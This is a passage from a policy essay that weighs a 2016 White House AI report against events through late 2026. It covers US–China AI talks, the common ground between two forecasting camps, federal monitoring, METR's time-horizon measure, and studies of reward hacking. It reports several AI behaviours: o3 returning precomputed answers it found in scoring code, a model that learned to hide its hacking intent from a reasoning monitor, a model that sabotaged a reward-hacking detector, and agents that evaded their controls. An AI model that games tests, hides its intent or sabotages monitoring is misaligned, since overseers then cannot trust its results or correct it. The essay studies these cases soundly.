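Other federal steps of 2026 also need no belief in superintelligence. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department group that targets misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. An order that Trump signed in June led to a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, officials finished it by the August deadline but would not say whether they would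 publish it, and observers expected it to resemble evaluations already under way. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force." According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. The federal reporting rules for very large training runs, introduced in 2023, come closer to needing a belief in superintelligence, since they were triggered by the size of a computation rather than by harm that had already occurred.

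### The dialogue with China

Talks between rival powers about the dangers of AI seem more like something that only people who fear AI would want. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on such talks in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except for the name of the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." Both described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by or in November, and a channel for contacting each other about incidents.

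Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command." The incident channel was meant to let either side warn the other promptly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he kept this separate from the race for the best AI, and that the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. The agreement has little formal standing so far, since it did not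 appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A sceptic can defend nearly all of this. A commander under pressure might follow a bad recommendation from a machine that is nowhere near General AI, which might lead to war. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that moving away from direct human control of weapons "involves some risks," and noted that the United States was taking part in international talks on autonomous weapons. Its present-risk agenda could have led to an agreement on human involvement.

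The broadest language comes closest to the fears described on page 8. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries an account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control." That appeal would have little point if losing control of AI were impossible. But after a year in which models broke out of their test environments, control is a present problem as well as a speculative one. This supports the Committee's claim, since more measures now make sense whether or not the fears are justified. It also makes later policy a poorer test of the claim, because governments now have other reasons to adopt almost any safety measure short of deliberately slowing AI down.

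### What the two camps could agree on

A more direct test is to ask people who accept the fears and people who reject them which policies they would support, and compare the answers. Six writers did this in November 2025.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence follows quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then brought the two groups together. The six writers' joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists policies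 that they all considered "sensible in any possible future world."

The list is long. They agreed that:

- nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave in line with people's values, so research on it deserves investment, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned;
- current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making;
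- the law should require developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their safety measures, with regular independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers;
- governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing;
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good;
- a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should be on the lookout for one.

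The two camps disagree sharply about superintelligence but still produced a common programme, which is the best evidence for the Committee's claim. Part of the programme addresses the danger on page 8, where the subcommittee imagined havoc if computers controlled many critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an intelligence explosion, but they want governments to watch for a secret one, partly because openness about AI development is useful even if no explosion happens.

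The common programme also goes further than the accord Washington adopted ten months later. Under the accord, outside audits are voluntary, the reports go to a company's own board, and none of the four layers protects whistleblowers. So even if the right policies are the same in both cases, it doesn't follow that concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy." The policies both camps favour may differ a good deal from a government's current ones, and people worried about superintelligence may be the first to propose them.

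However, the agreement covers only a short period. All six writers thought that "strong AGI," meaning systems that at least match the best humans at virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. Before then, they agreed, AI would behave like a normal technology. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. The two camps could share a programme partly because they thought the period they disagreed about was still a few years away. The Committee had similarly put off the contested period, but by decades.

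They also disagree about what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment research helps, but that much of the control over AI will come from other methods. The *AI 2027* group accepts this for weaker systems but expects those other methods to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Two governments could fund the same research topics and still divide the money very differently, depending on which view they accept.

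### Where the overlap ends

The disagreement became much more visible in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes part of the plan, in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate all existing ones. Because neither country trusts the other, the arrangement would have to make cheating impossible.

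This measure makes sense only if the fears have some basis. If they are baseless, the world would give up years of useful technology, and two rival governments would go to enormous trouble to prevent a disaster that was never coming. If they are justified, the measure might be the most valuable thing either government ever does. Policies that include such a plan can hardly be called "almost exactly the same" as policies that don't. U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari has gone further and called for a ban on superintelligence, saying the ban could not wait until 2027.

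The Committee's defenders can reply that nobody needed such a plan in 2016. That is probably true of the plan as a whole, though it is less clearly true of the groundwork for it. Keeping track of chips from the day they leave the factory is much easier than finding them all years later, and the American and Chinese governments might trust each other a little more by now if they had been discussing AI safety for a decade. But it was far from obvious in 2016 that advanced AI would depend so heavily on huge numbers of specialised chips, so officials might easily have tracked the wrong thing. Early talks with China would have cost little, and they would have carried less of that risk because they did not require anyone to predict how advanced AI would be built.

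## The claim that work on present risks prepares for later ones

The worked example above depended heavily on how much policy on present risks would reduce the long-term danger without extra measures. The National Science and Technology Council's Committee addressed this in only one sentence, on page 8, where it recommended dealing with the "less extreme risks" of the present, in areas such as security, privacy and safety, and funding research on longer-term capabilities.

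Calling present risks "less extreme" assumes that they lie on a single scale with future ones, so that a superintelligence beyond human control would be a much worse case of something officials had already dealt with. If so, small cases are good practice for large ones. But on page 7 the Council had argued that a "broad chasm" lies between Narrow and General AI, and that solutions to narrow problems don't generalise. It isn't obvious why safety measures would be an exception.

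One reply is that AI systems that work by different methods may still fail in similar ways. The methods that make a program good at Go won't make it good at driving, but a Go program and a self-driving car can both do what their designers rewarded instead of what the designers wanted. The Council didn't make this reply, though it quoted at length from a paper that did.

### The cleaning robot and the bridge

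Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which machine learning can cause accidents. By an accident they meant that designers had one objective in mind and the system they built for it did something harmful and unexpected. Dario Amodei, then at Google, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, and page 33 of the federal report reproduces the paper's list, which uses a cleaning robot as its example:

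- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
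- Distributional shift: habits that it learned on factory floors are dangerous in an office.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately chose a robot that is not very clever and a story in which nobody wants any harm, because they thought that talk of superintelligent agents could make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative. They still expected the five problems to matter more as AI became more capable, and they thought work on them would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. They noted, for instance, that side effects look much alike across very different tasks, so a good solution might transfer. The subcommittee could have cited this to support the capacity claim, but it used the robot to make a point about the present. A system can have a superhuman ability to detect dirt and still lack common sense, and researchers were making "slow progress" on that.

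The subcommittee itself proposed learning from older kinds of engineering. People who build aircraft, power plants and bridges know how to verify a design, manage risk and put together a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. On page 34, the National Science and Technology Council described how engineering fields mature from a craft of talented amateurs, through a commercial stage with rules of thumb, to a profession with well-established theory, and said that machine learning could still be "as much art as science." In Recommendation 19, it therefore asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering." The recommendation assigns no task to any federal agency.

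Specialists already knew that the comparison with aircraft has limits. Amodei and colleagues praised a successful effort to verify the federal aircraft collision avoidance system mathematically, but added that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that parts of general software safety engineering apply to AI, but warns against relying on them alone. Unlike a bridge, an AI system may also change its behaviour to pass an inspection, because training rewards whatever raises its score, including tricks that fool the people or programs doing the scoring.

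### The money for long-term research

The second half of the capacity claim depends on funding. The National Science and Technology Council put federal spending on unclassified AI-related research and development at about $1.1 billion in 2015, with a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. Recommendation 13 calls for the government to prioritise "basic and long-term AI research" and for a steady increase in federal and private spending, but it doesn't name an amount.

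The case for the increase was economic. Private firms underinvest in basic research because they pay the full cost but get only part of the benefit. The president's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that doubling or tripling research spending in all fields would make the country better off by speeding up growth. Its chairman, Jason Furman, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

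In Recommendation 13, "long-term" therefore describes research that takes many years to produce results. The term has a different meaning on page 8, where the Committee also wanted research on how to manage the challenges of more capable machines. An agency could fully follow Recommendation 13 while spending every extra dollar on making AI more powerful, which might bring the long-term risks closer.

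The report gives only total spending and does not set aside money or a programme for long-term safety. It leaves the research agenda to a companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. Reserving even a small share, such as one percent of the 2016 total ($12 million), would have made the Committee's promise easier to check.

### Reward hacking as a test

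Of the five problems, reward hacking is a particularly good test of the claim that work on present risks builds the capacity to handle later ones, because most research on it in 2016 was theoretical and developers can now measure it in their products.

Suppose, for example, that an office has ten messes and a robot clears one a minute. At the end of each minute, it loses a point for every mess its camera can see. The robot loses 9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0 = 45 points if it cleans with the camera uncovered, but none if it covers the camera at the start. If it tries covering the camera during training, the training will strengthen that behaviour, because the score is all the training process can detect.

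Amodei and colleagues listed six causes, and this example illustrates several of them. A robot sees the world only through imperfect sensors, so its designers have to reward what it perceives. A measure that normally tracks success may stop doing so once a system tries hard to maximise it, as when a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain. A more complicated system is more likely to have an exploitable flaw, and the researchers predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI systems and their environments grew more complex.

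The prediction was right. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated on two sets of tasks. On the first set, mostly software tasks, o3 cheated in about 0.7 percent of more than a thousand runs. On the second, which tested AI research engineering, it cheated in about 30 percent of 128 runs. METR suggested that cheating was more common on the second set because o3 could usually read the scoring code there. When one task required a faster program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it as its own. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user had wanted, it answered no, so a simple misunderstanding of the task can't explain the cheating.

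The 2016 paper had also suggested ten remedies, which it called preliminary. Some had known flaws from the start. Capping the reward, for instance, does not stop a robot from closing its eyes. Another remedy was the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that alerts people when a system exploits it, but Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable system might recognize it.

OpenAI met a similar difficulty when it used one model to monitor another's written reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) reports that, during training on coding tasks, the monitor caught 95 percent of hacks when it could read the reasoning and 60 percent when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed a hack, the model being trained learned to keep hacking without writing down its intention.

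Anthropic, which Amodei now leads, found a way to reduce one consequence of the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) describe how they taught a model about possible hacks and then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still hacked almost every time.

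The earlier work had named the problem, explained its causes well and offered some partial defences, but had not solved it. Amodei and colleagues had expected this, writing that a full solution "seems very difficult." Their work was still useful preparation, since evaluators in 2025 knew what to look for and developers had ideas to try. It supports the Committee's view that studying ordinary systems can reveal problems that matter more later, but gives less support to the idea that such study builds the capacity to solve them in time. Amodei and colleagues also worked at Google, OpenAI and two universities, so their success is weak evidence about whether the government's own plan would have produced the same research.

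### The debate about near-term and long-term concerns

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute defended something close to the capacity claim six days before the White House report came out. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that present and later risks are "not so distinct." Society may want to ensure that a drone targeting terrorists spares civilians, and may one day want to ensure that a superintelligence built for the stock market doesn't attack people. In both cases, the machine has to avoid causing harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

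Baum (2018) developed the argument in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and offered the 2016 robot paper as an example of "timeless" technical research that both could support. He also argued that making policy for self-driving cars prompts legal scholars to learn how AI works and creates jobs for AI experts in government, and that both will be useful if more dangerous systems arrive. This version of the capacity claim can be true even if none of the technical fixes carry over. But it depends on the government keeping the people it trains, and Baum acknowledged that high salaries in industry made AI experts hard to attract.

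Baum also quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that creating a broad, human-level intelligence is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating a narrow one. If Goertzel is right and the difference also applies to safety work, much less research is timeless than Baum hoped.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also thought it a mistake to treat the two sets of concerns as disconnected, because research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. This is easier to defend than the capacity claim because it allows for harmful effects as well as helpful ones. For example, a rule written for today's systems might become an obstacle when officials need a different one.

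Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels and cited the White House report as an example of treating "long-term" and general AI as the same thing. They separated four questions that the labels combine: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme. The answers can vary independently. For example, unfair decisions by today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations. Studying that problem could be very important without teaching researchers how to control a more capable machine. The capacity claim depends on lessons carrying over as AI becomes more advanced, so it concerns only the first question.

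Later contributions have focused more on getting the two camps to cooperate than on whether the lessons carry over. The agreement Stix and Maas proposed would work even if the lessons don't carry over, since each side could back a shared project for its own reasons. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommended separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Some AI ethics researchers were then outraged by the attention going to human extinction, and Sætra and Danaher feared that the quarrel might leave both kinds of risk unmanaged. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) returned to the technical question by matching three of the five problems with real cases and looking for what existing frameworks miss. Applying the 2016 ideas even to present-day systems evidently takes further work.

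### Whether privacy and fairness work carries over

The claim that work on present risks builds capacity for later ones is weakest for privacy and fairness. The Committee names privacy in its sentence on page 8, and fairness appears on page 30, where the National Science and Technology Council called the technical challenges of fairness and safety "related." Amodei and colleagues list both as related topics, separate from their five problems.

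The report gives the example of a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. The developers had tested it and found it accurate on a high percentage of photos, but they had not looked closely enough at faces. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the best protection against unintended outcomes was a long list of possible bad ones, with specialised tests to rule out each. This is sensible for a captioning program, because it labels a photo the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and the developers can apologise for and fix any problem they miss.

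Neither condition has to hold for a very capable system. It may find a strategy that nobody put on the list, or behave well only when it detects a test, and in either case passing the test is poor evidence of safety. If it also controls something important, the developers may not get a second attempt. Privacy techniques help even less, because removing names from medical records protects patients but does not affect what a machine will do to achieve a goal.

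The best argument for this claim is that unfairness and reward hacking often begin with the same mistake, which is relying on a measure that usually tracks what designers care about but sometimes doesn't. The report describes a hypothetical program that flags names as false if the first name is unique, because a unique first name is probably invented. The rule may work well across the population and still wrongly flag members of a small ethnic group whose names are rare. Someone who has spent years finding such failures and persuading companies to fix them has learned skills that a safety auditor needs.

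The answer only partly works, because the name-checking program isn't searching for ways around its measure. Security work is closer to the control problem, since security researchers assume an intelligent opponent who will look for weaknesses. One of the 2016 remedies, isolating an AI system from its own reward signal, was borrowed directly from security. The Committee listed security, privacy and safety side by side, as though progress on any of them were equally good preparation. A government that took the capacity claim seriously would have had reason to favour security and accident research over privacy when allocating funds.

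## The plan to watch for milestones toward general AI

The government needed to find out early if the Committee was wrong about when General AI would arrive. The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report said that monitoring AI around the world would give "early warning" of changes that might require new US policy (p. 2). Pages 23 and 24 explain how the monitoring was supposed to work.

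### Who was to watch, and what they would look at

The Council suggested surveying AI experts repeatedly to see how their opinions changed. It also suggested forecasting tournaments, such as prediction markets, in which people earn money for accurate predictions. Researchers could also analyse trends in publications and patents, which the Council said often predict new technology accurately, and companies could report on their own progress.

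Surveys of experts can be useful despite the report's warning that AI forecasts have a poor record, because forecasts that are consistently wrong can still show a change. If experts' median date for General AI moves 15 years earlier within a few years, officials can learn from the shift even if both dates are wrong. Academics and non-profits ran such surveys after 2016, and the dates moved earlier.

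Three recommendations assigned the work:

- **Recommendation 10** was for the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. It was to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials in the administration, especially on milestones, and update its list of milestones as knowledge advanced and expert opinion changed. It was also to consider reporting to the public "when appropriate."
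- **Recommendation 11** was for "the Government," which was to monitor AI in other countries. The Council did not name an agency, although the CIA and the National Security Agency both had seats on the subcommittee.
- **Recommendation 12** was for industry, which was to keep the government informed of its progress and of any milestones it might reach soon.

At the 2016 workshops and meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could recognise a milestone, especially one suggesting that General AI was close. The answers fell into three groups, each with a different idea of how General AI would come about.

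### Broader, less structured tasks

Some researchers expected Narrow AI systems to broaden gradually until a single system could handle many tasks without clear rules. The Council's example of a milestone was a robot that could do the full range of routine housework as well as a person.

Nobody appears to have built one. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have people remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

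Progress was much faster for work done on a computer. In 2016, translating a letter, summarising a report and writing a short program usually required separate systems. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, one model could do all three from ordinary written instructions. AI has therefore met the researchers' description of the milestone, but not the Council's example of it.

The robot was a poor example because General AI only has to match people at cognitive tasks. A machine could do that and still be unable to load a dishwasher, so an official waiting for the robot might get no warning.

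### One method in place of many

Other researchers saw AI as a collection of separate methods, each suited to different applications, and expected progress to come from unifying them. A milestone would be a single method that could handle a range of applications that had previously needed separate methods.

AI reached the milestone of one method covering many kinds of task between about 2017 and 2022. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks, in 2017 and used it for translation. By 2020, researchers were using transformers to write text and recognise images. In 2022, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato did some of these things badly, but the milestone did not require doing them well.

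The milestone is so vague that its date is open to argument. An official could have declared it passed when the report came out in October 2016, because neural networks had already displaced older methods in both speech and image recognition. An official with a stricter standard could still deny it today, since developers connect language models to separate search engines and calculators.

### Transfer learning

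A third group thought progress would come from solving particular technical problems. They most often mentioned transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to help with others. In the Council's example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

Part of this came true within weeks. In November 2016, Google researchers reported a system that could translate Portuguese into Spanish without training on any examples of that pairing. It had learned from translations between each language and English.

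In 2018, OpenAI and Google showed that a model trained on a lot of ordinary text could adapt to many language tasks with a little extra training. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) often needed only a few examples in its instructions, and by 2023 chatbots could write Russian verse on request. A reasonable observer would have considered this milestone passed by 2020.

### Whether the milestones gave any warning

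The Council hoped that milestones would "represent or foreshadow" large advances, and transfer learning was a good milestone by that standard. The 2018 results came four years before ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots famous, so they would have given useful warning to an official who understood them.

It is harder to say whether the milestones served as warnings of General AI. Most researchers don't think General AI has arrived, so nobody knows how far ahead of it the milestones came. The Council also didn't estimate how much time might remain after each milestone. An official who learned in 2020 that transfer learning had arrived could have concluded that General AI was either five or fifty years away.

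### METR's time horizon

A numerical measure avoids some of this vagueness. One of the best known is the time horizon, which the non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI itself may finish much sooner.

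METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. It estimates how long each takes a skilled person, largely by timing people who do it. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent. Suppose *h* is one hour and *k* is 1. The system then has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour one.

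In the 2025 paper, the horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), a few minutes for GPT-4, and a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and METR thought the pace might have increased in 2024.

Measured horizons have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. Suppose METR has ten eight-hour tasks and wants to know whether a system's horizon is 20 hours or 40. With *k* at 1, the system should complete about seven of the ten if its horizon is 20 hours and about eight if it is 40, so a single lucky success could double the estimate. Longer tasks would help, but timing skilled people on work that takes them several days is slow and expensive.

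The time horizon would have suited the subcommittee's purpose better than the housecleaning robot, because officials could have tracked it from year to year. But it measures the length of tasks rather than their variety, and a system that can do two days of programming may still fail at simple tasks in other fields. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most practical uses, and in the example above, the horizon for 80 percent success is only a quarter as long.

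### What happened to the subcommittee

The subcommittee does not appear to have published a new list of milestones before Obama left office in January 2017. Later that year, its co-chair, Garris, described its work in a set of slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the slides, the subcommittee's charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017 and gave it seven functions, including reporting to federal officials on how government and industry were using and developing AI. Garris mentioned milestones among the report's recommendations but did not list any, and the future work he described was mostly about coordinating research.

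The Trump administration revived the subcommittee in 2018. *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (Defense One, 2018) describes it as the operations and implementation arm of a new, more senior Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The National Science and Technology Council gave the Select Committee a charter with five functions, such as planning research and improving access to federal data, but watching for milestones was not among them. *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2018) reports that the Select Committee gave the subcommittee guidance on its tasks in November 2018 while discussing a new version of the national research plan, but it does not mention milestones either.

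The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) still describes the subcommittee as watching for "important technology milestones," in almost the same words as in 2016. But the report is organised around nine research strategies, and none of them is about the approach of General AI. The subcommittee had meanwhile taken on other work. For example, NIST, the government's standards institute, told Congress that the subcommittee had created the role of federal AI standards coordinator.

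Congress gave part of the job to a different body in 2021. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* provision requires a committee of outside experts to advise the president on the state of AI science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence." The committee must report at least once every three years, which is slow for a field that changes this quickly. At a doubling time of seven months, METR's time horizon would grow about 35-fold in three years. In July 2025, the committee's page at NIST showed no scheduled meetings.

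### The reporting rule for large training runs

President Joe Biden introduced stronger monitoring with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

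Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the main threshold for models in

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) says that officials from many agencies met three months after the order to review their progress.

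The rule improved on the 2016 plan by legally requiring companies to report, whereas Recommendation 12 had relied on their goodwill. Companies could also work out for themselves whether a training run exceeded the threshold, without arguing about what counted as a milestone, and officials would learn about a model before it was trained.

The threshold was weak because computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Better methods let developers get the same performance from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it is meant to catch. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Week's *AI* places the repeal in a period when Trump championed the industry, before his administration turned back towards oversight in 2026.

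### Federal monitoring in late 2026

The federal government now looks mainly for particular dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Security agencies are to build classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model does well enough, the government designates it a "covered frontier model" and asks the developer for access up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objected that nobody outside could catch mistakes.

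A small centre at NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does most of the civilian testing. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 leading models, and the best got roughly 67 percent right. NIST has also set up a platform that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

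Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics worry that this will politicise its findings, while others think it might bring the centre more influence and money.

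The Pentagon has the assignment closest to the 2016 plan. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee must analyse which technologies might lead to artificial general intelligence and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, much as Recommendation 11 proposed. It must meet at least every three months, and the public part of its report is due by 31 January 2027. Its mandate ends in December 2027, so it will not provide permanent monitoring.

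Testing for particular dangers has a clear advantage over looking for milestones, because an official who learns that a model can hack into power stations knows what to worry about. But a government that tests only for cyberattacks and chemical weapons might not notice that models were becoming much better at AI research, the ability that would drive the intelligence explosion described on page 8.

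### The warning about secrecy

In 2016, commercial laboratories regularly published their findings. The National Science and Technology Council warned that competition might make them more secretive, which could make progress harder to monitor and increase public concern.

The prediction about secrecy was right. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it, citing competition as one reason. Other leading developers have also withheld such details, so outside researchers have to estimate them. Now that Biden's order has been revoked, no general federal rule requires companies to report them even to the government. Secrecy also makes publication trends less useful, because companies may not publish their most important results.

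A larger difficulty is that developers may use a powerful model internally for months, or decide not to release it. The products on sale then show only what the industry could do some time ago. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, aimed particularly at "high-risk, non-public systems," according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under these practices, developers should tell the government if an AI agent evades their controls, or nearly does. This is a more specific version of Recommendation 12, and compliance is still voluntary.

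The Council did not anticipate that the government would become secretive as well. The White House's framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models was still unpublished in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that when officials finished the framework in August, they did not disclose what it would measure or when testing would start. Keeping some cyber tests secret makes sense, since developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers might learn from it. But the public can't tell whether anyone in government is monitoring AI competently.

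### Signals without actions

The Council described what to look for and who should hear about it, but it did not say what to do if AI reached a milestone. This would have been a serious gap even if the monitoring had worked perfectly. In an interview that MIRI quoted, Obama also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks," and he left the response to later generations.

Biden's reporting rule had much the same gap, because it required companies that exceeded the threshold to report but did not stop them from continuing. The 2026 order goes slightly further. A high enough score on the classified tests leads to a specific request for early access, which the developer can refuse.

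The Council had a reasonable excuse for not setting automatic rules, since its milestones were too vague to support them. An expensive response to Google's translation results in November 2016 would probably have been a mistake. Officials also need room for judgment when they don't know what the next system will look like.

No one in government had to reconsider the report's judgment on page 8 that superintelligence should have little impact on policy, even if AI passed every milestone on the list. The Council could have recommended that the Committee on Technology publish a statement within six months of each milestone on whether it still held that view. This would have taken a few weeks of staff time, and the first statement would have been due by about 2020.

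## What President Obama said about general AI

President Obama discussed many of the same questions in a conversation that *Wired* published on 12 October 2016, the day the report came out. He was guest-editing the magazine's November issue and, according to MIT News, chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to talk with him about AI. Scott Dadich, *Wired*'s editor-in-chief, moderated. According to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, the three spoke at the White House in August, about two months before the Committee published its conclusions.

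### Specialised and general AI

Dadich asked Obama when he had realised that the age of AI had arrived. Obama replied that AI had been "seeping into our lives in all sorts of ways" without people noticing, partly because popular culture had coloured their idea of it (Futurism, *Obama*). He was talking about specialised AI, his term for the report's Narrow AI.

On general AI, Obama described computers that become smarter than people, decide that people are "not all that useful," and either drug them or put them in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016) quotes him as saying that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that."

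Obama said he got this impression from his top science advisers. The most senior of them was Holdren, who co-signed the cover letter describing human-level machines as "very unlikely" within 20 years. Both forecasts probably came from the same people, so the president's agreement with the report is weak evidence about timing. His forecast is also less specific, with no date or probability.

He still thought general AI was "worth thinking about" because it "stretches our imaginations" and raises questions of choice and free will that also matter for specialised AI (quoted in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, 2016). Obama thought that imagining later systems might help with present ones, which is nearly the reverse of the Committee's hope that work on present systems would prepare people for later ones.

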